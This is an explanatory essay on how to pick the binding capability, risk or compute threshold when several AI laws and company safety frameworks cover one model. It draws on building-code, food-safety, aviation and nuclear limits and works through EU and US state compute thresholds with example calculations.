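# Choosing one capability or risk threshold when several standards apply to the same AI model

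## What it means for several thresholds to apply to one model

In AI governance, a threshold is a stated value or description that triggers a duty or restriction once a model reaches it. The developer may then have to assess the model's risks, notify an authority, protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft, or hold back a release. Legislators set thresholds in statutes, and developers set them in safety frameworks, their published policies on severe risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. One model can fall under several of these texts at once, so its developer needs to know which threshold is binding, meaning which one determines in practice what the developer must do.

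GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example. OpenAI intends its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. The company also applies its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Whether Astra crosses a threshold therefore depends on which of the three standards is used. The European threshold is crossed if training took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs), and the Californian threshold if it took more than 10^26. OpenAI's own thresholds are based on tests of what the model can do, and the results vary by subject. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, one tier lower at High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement, the capacity to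 speed up AI research.

A model can also be above one legal threshold and below the other. One that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would be above the European threshold and below the Californian one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of rules for advanced AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts around fifteen known models between the two thresholds as of May 2026 and only three above both.

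### Compute, capability and risk

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything that exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. Most of the disagreement about AI thresholds is over which quantity to use.

A compute threshold, such as the European one, is based on the number of operations used in training. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and so knows early which duties are coming. But the figure is a poor guide to danger. Bommasani and colleagues point out that better algorithms get more ability from the same compute, that developers now use a growing share of compute to run models rather than train them, and that the figure doesn't measure how a model spreads through the economy.

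A capability threshold describes what a model can do or help someone do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* sets out a cybersecurity threshold under which a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Deciding whether a model meets this threshold takes judgment as well as tests. OpenAI set Astra to work on a widely used browser, and after 29 hours the model had an exploit for a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It had one for the official release 12 hours later. Irregular, an outside security lab, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI judged that Astra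 had met the threshold, though someone with a stricter definition of "hardened" could have hesitated.

AI companies usually use capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, and every policy in the survey's original 2024 edition used capability thresholds. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, explains that capabilities are more closely linked to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk.

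A risk threshold limits the probability and size of harm directly. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sketches a similar threshold for AI, which would cap how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

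Koessler and colleagues advise companies to define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then make decisions mainly by the capability thresholds. Compute thresholds serve as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. They reason that people care about risk itself, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. There is little data on past incidents, the worst outcomes are rare, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have the intelligence on attackers. A company whose launch depends on a low risk estimate also has an incentive to produce one. They suggest giving separate assessors separate steps of a scenario, so that one person estimates how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it.

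A bad risk estimate can do less damage if a company uses risk thresholds only indirectly, to help set capability thresholds, but a capability threshold derived from a wrong estimate will still be set in the wrong place. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform the decision but not determine it, and they would let a company keep a capability threshold where it is if it has good grounds to distrust the estimate.

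### Limits on the same quantity

Suppose two standards limit the same thing in the same unit. The strictest-applies rule, under which the most restrictive limit governs, is then a matter of arithmetic. With limits L₁ to Lₙ and a margin factor m of at least 1:

binding limit = min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ) / m

Suppose one standard caps the yearly probability of a certain harm at 5% and another caps it at 2%. A developer who wants to act well before reaching the stricter cap might divide it by 2, giving an internal limit of 1%. Staying under 1% satisfies both standards, and the gap between 1% and 2% is a safety margin that allows for error in the estimate.

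If each standard comes with its own factor, the developer has to divide each ceiling by its factor before taking the smallest result. A 5% ceiling with a factor of 10 gives 0.5%, and a 2% ceiling with a factor of 2 gives 1%, so the 5% ceiling sets the stricter limit.

Two probability limits concern the same quantity only if they cover the same events, over the same period, in the same territory, and use the same baseline. The baselines differ if, for example, one standard limits the total risk of cyberattacks while another limits only the risk the model adds. Koessler and colleagues give an example from rocket launches. US rules used to set three separate limits of 30 in a million, one each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. A later rule replaced them with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. The two rules were almost equally strict, because the old limits add up to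 90 in a million and the new limit is 100 in a million. Comparing only the individual numbers would make the old rule look more than three times as strict.

The two rules can still give different results for the same launch. A launch with a debris risk of 50 in a million and a risk of 10 in a million from each of the other two dangers would fail the old rule but pass the new one, because its total is only 70 in a million. Merging limits lets a developer offset a higher risk from one danger with a lower risk from another, which a regulator may or may not want.

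### Limits on different quantities

Limits of 10^26 operations, a Critical rating in cybersecurity and a 2% chance of catastrophe can't be directly ranked by strictness, because they aren't on the same scale. The developer can either meet each limit separately or translate them all into a common unit.

Meeting every limit is legally safer, but the combined requirement can be stricter than any of the standards alone. For example, according to CSIS, the European code covers a wider range of incidents than the US state laws, including violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to the environment, and it allows ten days to report a death. New York's law covers fewer incidents but generally allows only 72 hours, so neither regime is stricter overall. A developer who wants a single procedure for both has to apply the New York deadline to the European list, and will report some events much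 faster than either regime requires.

Translation avoids this, but it needs a risk model, which is an account of the steps that lead from a model's abilities to actual harm. Koessler and colleagues describe fixing the acceptable risk, mapping the main paths to harm, and finding the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. As a made-up example, suppose that a risk threshold allows a model to add at most 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a successful attack on a power grid, and that 20 groups try each year, each with a 0.1% chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of at least one success is then about 2%, and the model may raise it to 3%. This means the model may raise each group's chance by half, from 0.1% to 0.15%.

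That multiple measures uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with working without the model. The risk threshold can now be stated as a capability threshold, an uplift of 1.5. If a second standard forbids any uplift above 2, the two can be compared, and the risk threshold is stricter.

The result depends heavily on the guess about the number of attackers. With 5 groups instead of 20, the yearly chance without AI is about 0.5%. The first standard then allows the model to raise it to 1.5%, an uplift of 3, so the second standard, with its ceiling of 2, is stricter. Two developers who read the same standards and run the same tests on the same model could therefore disagree about which threshold binds them if they guess different numbers of attackers.

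A common unit also shows whether a company treats different dangers consistently. Koessler and colleagues warn that without one, a company may unknowingly set its thresholds for autonomy and persuasion at quite different levels of risk. People who agree on the unit may still disagree on how much risk is acceptable. Across the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion.

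### Other ways to choose, and who wants a single line

The strictest-applies rule has three main alternatives. Parties can agree on a common minimum, a threshold loose enough for all of them to accept, and each can then set a stricter one for itself. They can use equivalence, where meeting one standard counts as meeting another. For example, a state might accept a document that a company wrote for the EU. Or they can rely on precedence, where a higher law displaces a lower one, as a federal statute could displace state laws in the United States.

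These methods differ in how they affect the strictness of a developer's obligations. The strictest-applies rule can only tighten them. A common minimum tends to settle near whatever the least willing party will accept. CSIS calls the measures that laws and voluntary codes now share a "minimum common denominator" and doubts that they are enough. Under equivalence or precedence, the effect depends on which standard the developer ends up having to follow.

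A developer has practical reasons to want a single internal threshold. It trains a model once, tests it with one set of staff and then has to decide whether to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this pattern. It keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including practices that go beyond the law, and applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. A single threshold can also help keep a developer honest. Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to argue, after estimating a risk, that it was acceptable all along, and that a limit fixed beforehand makes this harder. A company with five thresholds and no rule for choosing among them could pick the most convenient one after seeing the estimate.

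Regulators may want to share a threshold so that they can compare one company's results with another's. Bommasani and colleagues call harmonisation across jurisdictions critical to reducing the burden on developers. But they reject the idea that a single metric could serve every purpose, because different rules have different aims. A rule meant to spare start-ups can reasonably use headcount or revenue, while a rule against misuse should be based on what the model can do.

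### Where experts agree

Most experts seem to hold a similar combination of views. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts from government, business, academia and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024.

| Statement | Mean score |
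|---|---|
| Outside parties should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Different types of threshold should use different metrics | 1.13 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
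| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents supported harmonisation but clearly rejected any single threshold. These answers are consistent if they wanted the same set of several thresholds everywhere. Other answers support this reading. Respondents favoured having a threshold for unacceptable risk (1.25) and wanted different thresholds for different kinds of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22). They were much less sure how many tiers of risk threshold there should be, with two tiers scoring 0.02 and more than two scoring 0.50.

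Survey respondents' answers varied most on the statement that some thresholds should use training compute, and the differences were partly between sectors. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 on using compute to pick out models for further scrutiny, while everyone else averaged 0.79.

Support for the three-step advice of Koessler and colleagues was weaker than its influence might suggest. Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds scored 0.56, compared with 1.22 for using risk thresholds to inform release decisions directly. Private-sector respondents were close to neutral on setting capability thresholds this way (−0.08, against 0.70 for the rest). Respondents were neutral on average (0.00) about whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block release, which Schuett and colleagues attribute mainly to the unreliability of risk estimates.

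These figures deserve some caution. Schuett is also an author of the three-step advice. The survey had no question about whether thresholds are a good tool, which may have led respondents to assume that they are. Respondents also answered before California passed its law in 2025, so few of them could have had experience of several legal thresholds applying to the same model.

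## How building, food, aviation and nuclear rules combine limits and add margins

Regulators in older industries have dealt with conflicting limits and uncertain measurements for decades. US building codes have a written rule for choosing between conflicting requirements, and food regulators have a standard way to calculate a safety margin. Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits on the probability of deadly failures.

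### Building codes

The International Building Code is a model code that US states and cities adopt as law, often with changes. Under Section 102.1, "the most restrictive shall govern" when different sections specify different materials, methods or other requirements. If one section requires a wall that resists fire for one hour and another requires two hours, the builder must build the two-hour wall. The one exception is a conflict between a general requirement and a specific one, where "the specific requirement shall be applicable", even if it is looser. This is the 2024 wording as quoted in *What happens when codes do not integrate?*, an article by IAPMO, which publishes competing codes.

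Massachusetts has adopted both sentences unchanged in the State Board of Building Regulations and Standards' *Code of Massachusetts Regulations*. The International Code Council, which writes the model code, announced that its *2027 International Building Code* would come out in mid-October 2026. The council's *2025 Group B Proposed Changes to the I-Codes* contains proposals to amend sections 101.3 and 102.2 but not 102.1.

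The exception can be hard to apply. In *Construction Type for Airport Traffic Control Tower*, a thread on a building-code forum, a designer posting as ajmille305 described a tower whose control room floor is 87 feet above the ground. The 2021 code's special table for control towers allows this height with Type IIA construction. The control room and roof could add 20 feet, for a total of about 107, but the code's general height table limits a building of this kind to 85 feet.

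If the strictest limit governed, the designer couldn't build the tower this way, and part of the control tower table would be useless. One reply in the thread therefore argued that the tower table governs, as the more specific rule. The designer wondered whether the "most restrictive" sentence overrode it. Another reply argued that this sentence covers conflicts over things like materials, not broad limits such as height. The best evidence for the tower table is a note under the general height table that refers readers to other chapters for exceptions.

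The exception makes sense because one organisation wrote both tables, and the people who drafted the tower table knew about the general limit and chose a different one for towers. An AI developer can't assume this about thresholds from different legislatures. California's threshold of 10^26 operations wasn't written as an exception to the European threshold of 10^25. Section 102.2 of the building code leaves local, state and federal law in force, so the builder has to comply with those laws as well as the code.

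Some cities also define what "strict" means. The City of Chicago counts a provision as more restrictive if it puts the greatest restriction on construction or occupancy. The City of San Mateo in California gives priority to whichever technical code provides greater safety to life, and uses the most restrictive provision for conflicts that don't involve sanitation, life safety or fire safety. If, for example, one code requires a door to stay locked against intruders and another requires it to open freely during a fire, neither requirement is stricter in general, but San Mateo's rule favours the one that lets people out.

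### Acceptable daily intake

Building officials choose between existing limits, but food regulators often have to derive a limit from animal experiments. This limit, called the acceptable daily intake, is the amount of a substance per kilogram of body weight that a person could consume every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk.

Researchers give groups of animals different doses and look for the highest dose at which they observe no harm. Regulators then divide this dose by an uncertainty factor, usually 100. A factor of 10 allows for the possibility that humans are more sensitive than the animals, and another factor of 10 allows for people who are more sensitive than the average person. If the highest harmless dose is 50 mg per kg per day, the calculation is:

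acceptable daily intake = 50 / (10 × 10) = 0.5 mg per kg per day

A person who weighs 60 kg could therefore consume 30 mg a day.

Each factor of 10 covers a particular gap in knowledge, so regulators can change it when the gap changes. If the harmless dose of 50 mg came from a study of people, regulators would not need the species factor, and the limit would be 5 mg. If important studies were missing, they could add another factor. They can also replace a default 10 with a figure based on data about the substance, which the UN handbook *Environmental Health Criteria* calls a chemical-specific adjustment factor.

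Some toxicologists dispute the common description of the factor of 100 as a worst-case allowance. The starting dose is uncertain. If researchers test 50 mg and 250 mg and see harm only at 250 mg, harm might begin anywhere between the two, so 50 mg may already include some margin. But a small experiment can miss harm. If a dose harms 5% of animals and researchers give it to 20, there is a 36% chance that none will show the effect. The two factors of ten include no allowance for this or for exposure to many chemicals at the same time.

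### Aviation and nuclear limits

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failures also comes from dividing by 100. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the calculation started from accident statistics. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of accidents, they caused about four per 10 million flight-hours. The goal was to get this below one per 10 million. On the assumption that a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each one is:

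(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The factor of 100 here divides one allowance among 100 hazards and adds no safety margin. If all 100 were at their limit, the total would be one accident per 10 million hours, which is the original goal. An aircraft with 300 such failures could meet the limit for every one of them and still have three times the intended risk. The same problem can arise for an AI company that sets separate limits for biology, cybersecurity and loss of control without calculating the total risk they allow.

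Britain's two nuclear limits, which Koessler and colleagues cite from the national regulator, also differ by a factor of 100. A risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. In British law this roughly means making improvements until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

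Suppose a plant has a risk of 1 in 50,000. The operator would probably have to install a £200,000 filter that halved the risk, but probably wouldn't have to carry out a £2 billion rebuild to get the same reduction. With a single limit at 1 in 10,000, the plant would already comply and the operator would have no legal reason to buy even the filter. The band therefore keeps operators under pressure to reduce risk without requiring the regulator to pick an exact safety margin. The disadvantage is that someone has to judge what is reasonable, and the operator has a financial interest in the answer.

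### Stacked caution

Each of these methods can be sensible alone, but combining them can produce a much stricter limit than anyone intended. Suppose an analyst estimates a risk by multiplying three uncertain factors, such as the number of people who attempt an attack, the share who succeed and the damage each success causes. The analyst cautiously sets each factor at its 95th percentile, a value that the true figure has only a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding. If the factors are independent, the resulting estimate is far above the 95th percentile for the overall risk, because all three factors are unlikely to be that high at once.

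The size of the effect is easy to calculate if each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, here with standard deviation σ. On the log scale, each factor's 95th percentile is 1.645σ above its median, so multiplying three of these values gives a result 3 × 1.645σ = 4.93σ above the median of the product. But independent errors partly cancel, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of only √3 × σ = 1.73σ. The result is therefore 4.93 / 1.73 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median, which is close to the 99.8th percentile.

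| Independent factors, each at its 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the true value is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99.0 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 1 in 460 |
| 4 | 99.95 | 1 in 2,000 |

This assumes that the factors are equally uncertain. If one factor's σ is five times that of each of the other two, the product of the three is at about the 98.7th percentile instead.

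The difference in the limit can be large. If each 95th percentile is ten times the middle value, using three of them multiplies the risk estimate by 1,000, although multiplying by 54 would reach the 95th percentile overall. In the food example, if each factor of 10 covers 95% of cases and the two are independent, together they cover 99%. A regulator content with 95% could divide by 26 rather than 100 and allow 1.9 mg per kg rather than 0.5.

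Taking the strictest of several limits adds further caution. If five regulators independently estimate the same safe limit, and their estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction, the lowest will usually be a little under half the correct value, before anyone adds a margin. A developer who then divides that estimate by 2 ends up with a limit less than a quarter of the correct value.

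The problem gets worse if the strictest limit already contains a margin. Suppose experts believe that serious danger begins when a model makes a criminal four times as likely to succeed, an uplift of 4. A regulator halves this to 2 to allow for error in the tests. A developer who doesn't know where the 2 came from halves it again, to 1, for the same reason. An uplift of 1 means no help, so any model that helped even slightly would exceed the developer's threshold. The strictest-applies formula from the previous section works as intended only if the developer knows what margins the limits already include.

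One reasonable defence of stacking is that errors often aren't independent. A single mistake can make all three factors too low, and if the factors are perfectly correlated, the product of their 95th percentiles is just the 95th percentile of their product. Correlated errors could easily occur with AI, because testers who fail to bring out a model's full abilities may underestimate its usefulness at every step of an attack. Another defence is that the percentiles may be wrong. A default factor of 10 is a convention, and nobody can be sure that it covers 95% of cases for a little-studied chemical.

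A society also relies on many limits at once. If regulators set 200 separate limits at the 95th percentile, they should expect about 10 to be too loose, compared with fewer than one at the 99.8th percentile. A strict default also gives companies a reason to pay for better data, which can justify a smaller factor.

I give these arguments more weight where a mistake could cause very large or irreversible harm, but they support choosing a high level of caution openly, not reaching it by accident.

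### What carries over to AI

In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit held a workshop on thresholds at the AI Action Summit in Paris, with people from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI companies and the EU's AI Office. Their summary, *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that frontier AI systems are new and keep changing, that there is little data on past incidents, and that general-purpose systems can cause harm in so many ways that the risk is hard to estimate. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

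That reply is right that a regulator doesn't need decades of accidents before setting a limit, but nuclear engineers had another source of evidence. They could estimate the chance of a rare accident by breaking it down into failures of pumps, valves and power supplies, many of which had known failure rates. AI developers have only begun to do something comparable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026), a review, describes AI risk modelling as nascent, though researchers have built nine models of cybersecurity risk. Cybersecurity is probably the easiest place to start. Workshop participants noted that cybercrime is an established problem while risks from autonomous AI are newer, and they warned against applying the same standard to both.

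AI incident records are also hard to use for setting limits. Ziosi and colleagues explain that many databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the incidents that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. Aviation's calculation began with accidents per flight-hour, but AI has no similarly reliable count of harms and no clear equivalent of flight-hours.

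Another difference is the baseline. Most safety-critical industries compare a system's total risk with a fixed limit. Many AI developers instead consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some alternative. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different alternatives, including human performance, the company's previous model and competitors' models. Considering only marginal risk can let total risk grow unnoticed. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can nearly double after seven models, even though each one passed. Some European transport rules also compare new systems with existing ones, but they prevent this growth by requiring the new system to add no risk.

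Food regulators can state every limit in milligrams per kilogram, but AI has no agreed unit that covers deaths, economic losses from cyberattacks and violations of privacy. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and often don't explain how to combine them. It is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. AI companies also mostly write their own capability thresholds, whereas in aviation the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how often catastrophic failures may occur. Developers often leave out the safety margin that the European code of practice requires.

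The numbers from these industries therefore don't transfer to AI, but some of the methods do. A developer can link each part of a margin to a particular gap in knowledge, as food regulators do, and remove that part if the gap closes. A regulator can combine a hard upper limit with a duty to keep reducing risk below it.

Aviation also has a method for risks that nobody can quantify. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) covers a general safety requirement that applies in addition to the specific rules for individual systems, with some exceptions. One is for evacuation equipment, such as emergency lighting. Evacuations happen for so many different reasons that the FAA considers their probability impossible to determine, so it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability for this equipment instead of the general requirement's probability analysis. A similar exception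 covers certain brake failures, where a specific rule limits the consequence of a single failure to at most doubling the aircraft's stopping distance.

AI capability thresholds are more like these exceptions than the one-in-a-billion limit, because they typically require specified safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability, without a calculation of the probability of disaster. But this approach depends on knowing that the safeguards work. Aircraft manufacturers can test emergency lighting repeatedly under realistic conditions, while many AI safeguards are recent, and Ziosi and colleagues found that some have no sustained record of real-world use.

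## Training compute: the European line at 10^25 and the US state line at 10^26

Compute thresholds are the easiest AI thresholds to compare because European and US state legislators chose the same unit. A developer can check one estimate of a model's training compute against both thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. But the laws differ in which operations count, which companies have duties and what those duties are, so the law with the lower threshold isn't always stricter.

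### Which models each law covers

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to qualify. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

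The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a provider can contest the presumption. They aren't binding, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the law. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will, and can argue in the notification that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

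The three US state laws have no such procedure. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained and adaptable one) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

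Under the original text of New York's RAISE Act, a model also had to cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. According to a client alert on JD Supra, that text also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means using a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Neither provision is in the definitions of the amended act, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026.

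METR's comparison of the four laws, updated in July 2026, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* give these dates:

| Law | Compute line | Duties begin | Later dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 2 August 2025 | Fines from 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 1 January 2026 | |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | 1 January 2027 | |
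| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | 1 January 2027 | Framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

### Two example runs

For some large language models, the Commission's guidelines estimate training compute as

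C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the developer offers this model in Europe, it has all the EU's systemic-risk duties, whatever its revenue. It has no duties for the model under the three state laws, even if it has another model above 10^26, because the state duties concern frontier models and this isn't one. California encourages developers to report serious incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it.

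Training a model with 1.67 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer has the same EU duties as for the smaller model, but California's law also applies, and the New York and Illinois laws will apply from January 2027.

The states' requirements depend on the developer's revenue. A developer with $400 million in revenue must publish a short transparency report, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. A developer with $600 million must also publish a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and normally report to the state every three months on risks from its internal use of the model. From 2028, Illinois will also require it to hire an independent auditor every year.

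California's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. The smaller company still has a legal duty to report incidents, but it doesn't face this penalty if it fails to.

### What counts toward the total

The EU and the states use the same unit but don't count exactly the same operations. All three states count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. Under their laws, a model that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model at release, but another 0.8 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would make it one. The EU also counts the developer's later training, because the European Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

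The Commission also counts the compute for generating synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. The state definitions don't mention data generation. Suppose a developer uses 9.2 × 10^25 operations for training and 1.2 × 10^25 for private synthetic data. The total is 1.04 × 10^26 by the Commission's method, which is above the state line, but 9.2 × 10^25 by a literal reading of the state laws, which is below it. A developer that copies its European figure into its Californian analysis may therefore be applying a stricter test than California's.

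The Commission does not count compute used for safety evaluations, failed experiments or the parent models used in distillation. Because of the last exclusion, if a developer uses a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^24, the smaller model can stay under the European line even if it has most of the larger one's abilities. The Commission could still designate the smaller model, but the states' definitions give them no similar power. New York's earlier text would have covered some distilled models like this.

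The laws also differ when one company modifies another's model. In the EU, the modifier becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 10^25. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Most fine-tuning uses far less than this.

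California and New York define a frontier developer partly by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use". A company that uses 7 × 10^25 operations to modify someone else's model, itself trained with 2 × 10^26, would exceed the EU's one-third limit, but it probably isn't a frontier developer in either state because it hasn't used 10^26 operations itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also concludes that companies that only use others' models or build applications on them fall outside New York's law. The Illinois definition lacks the "has used" phrase, which leaves more room for argument about heavy modification.

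### An estimate near the line

Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware. The formula in the Commission's guidelines is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is their peak speed and U is the share of that speed they actually reach. With 20,000 chips running for 35 days at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 3 × 10^25. If utilisation was really 40%, the total is only 2.4 × 10^25.

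The guidelines let providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they document their assumptions and believe the figure is accurate to within 30%. The three state laws set no accuracy standard, so a developer near 10^26 has to decide for itself how to treat the error.

Suppose a developer estimates 0.9 × 10^26, with an error of up to 30% either way. The true figure is then between 0.63 × 10^26 and 1.17 × 10^26. If every value in this range is equally likely, the chance of being above the state line is

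(1.17 − 1.00) / (1.17 − 0.63) ≈ 31%

If the errors instead follow a bell curve, with 95% of them inside the range, the chance is about 23%. Either way, the model is more likely below the line than above it, but a prudent developer should still treat it as a frontier model.

The best reason to comply early is that the model's total training compute can only go up. Another 0.1 × 10^26 operations would bring even the central estimate to the state line, and a developer could easily use that much on later reinforcement learning. Complying early also takes little extra work for a company that sells in Europe. Even the lowest plausible figure is more than six times the European line, so the company already has to assess the model's risks and report incidents, and it can reuse much of that work for the states. The possible fines are a weaker reason. A $1 million penalty is small for a company with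 revenue above $500 million, although several missing documents could count as several violations, and New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million.

If the true figure can be up to 30% above the estimate, the developer can be confident of staying below a line only if its estimate is below the line divided by 1.3. That limit is 7.7 × 10^25 for the states and 7.7 × 10^24 for the EU. This is the strictest-applies formula with a margin factor of 1.3.

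Unnecessary compliance would take more work for a company with no European business, because it has no European compliance work to reuse. Before deciding whether to comply, it can try to reduce the error in its compute estimate. The Commission allows a 30% error partly because providers may have to estimate compute before training ends. After training, the developer should have records of how many chips ran and for how long, and a more precise estimate might show whether the model exceeds the threshold.

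### Low triggers and heavy duties

It may seem cautious to take the lowest threshold from any law and combine it with the heaviest duties from any law. A developer would then apply everything to every model above 10^25. But this isn't what the strictest-applies rule requires. The two approaches are:

- **Strictest applicable duty:** find the laws whose own thresholds the model has crossed, then follow the strictest duty among those laws.
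- **Hybrid rule:** once the model crosses the lowest threshold in any law, follow the strictest duty in all of them.

The first approach and the hybrid rule give the same result for a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations by a large developer that sells everywhere. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the first approach requires only what the EU requires, while the hybrid rule adds the Illinois audit and New York's 72-hour deadline.

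On CSIS's figures for May 2026, the hybrid rule would extend the Illinois audit from three models to about eighteen if their developers all met the other conditions. Illinois legislators did not vote for that extension, and they may have accepted a demanding audit because so few companies would need one. California's legislature similarly said in SB 53 that it aimed to track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

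Similarly, a building code for hospitals doesn't apply to a garage just because it is stricter. A developer can still adopt the hybrid rule voluntarily, perhaps because one procedure for every model is easier to run. But a regulator who imposed it would be making a new law and should have to justify it as a new law.

The law with the lowest threshold isn't the strictest in every respect. According to METR, the audit in Illinois checks whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. The European code recommends giving outside evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. The code also allows only two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, compared with New York's 72 hours, but New York's deadline is shorter for most other incidents.

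California's law can be stricter than the EU's for some models, although its compute threshold is ten times higher. Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. California still requires the quarterly summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use. The EU's duties apply to providers that place a model on the European market. The European Commission counts some internal use as placing on the market, for example if the model is essential to a service for others, but purely internal research probably wouldn't qualify.

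### Compute as a bright line

A bright-line threshold sets in advance what is measured, what value triggers it and what happens then. Training compute suits this kind of threshold well because developers can estimate the total before training begins, as the European Commission expects them to. They don't have to wait for a test of whether the model can help build a weapon, or agree on what counts as passing that test.

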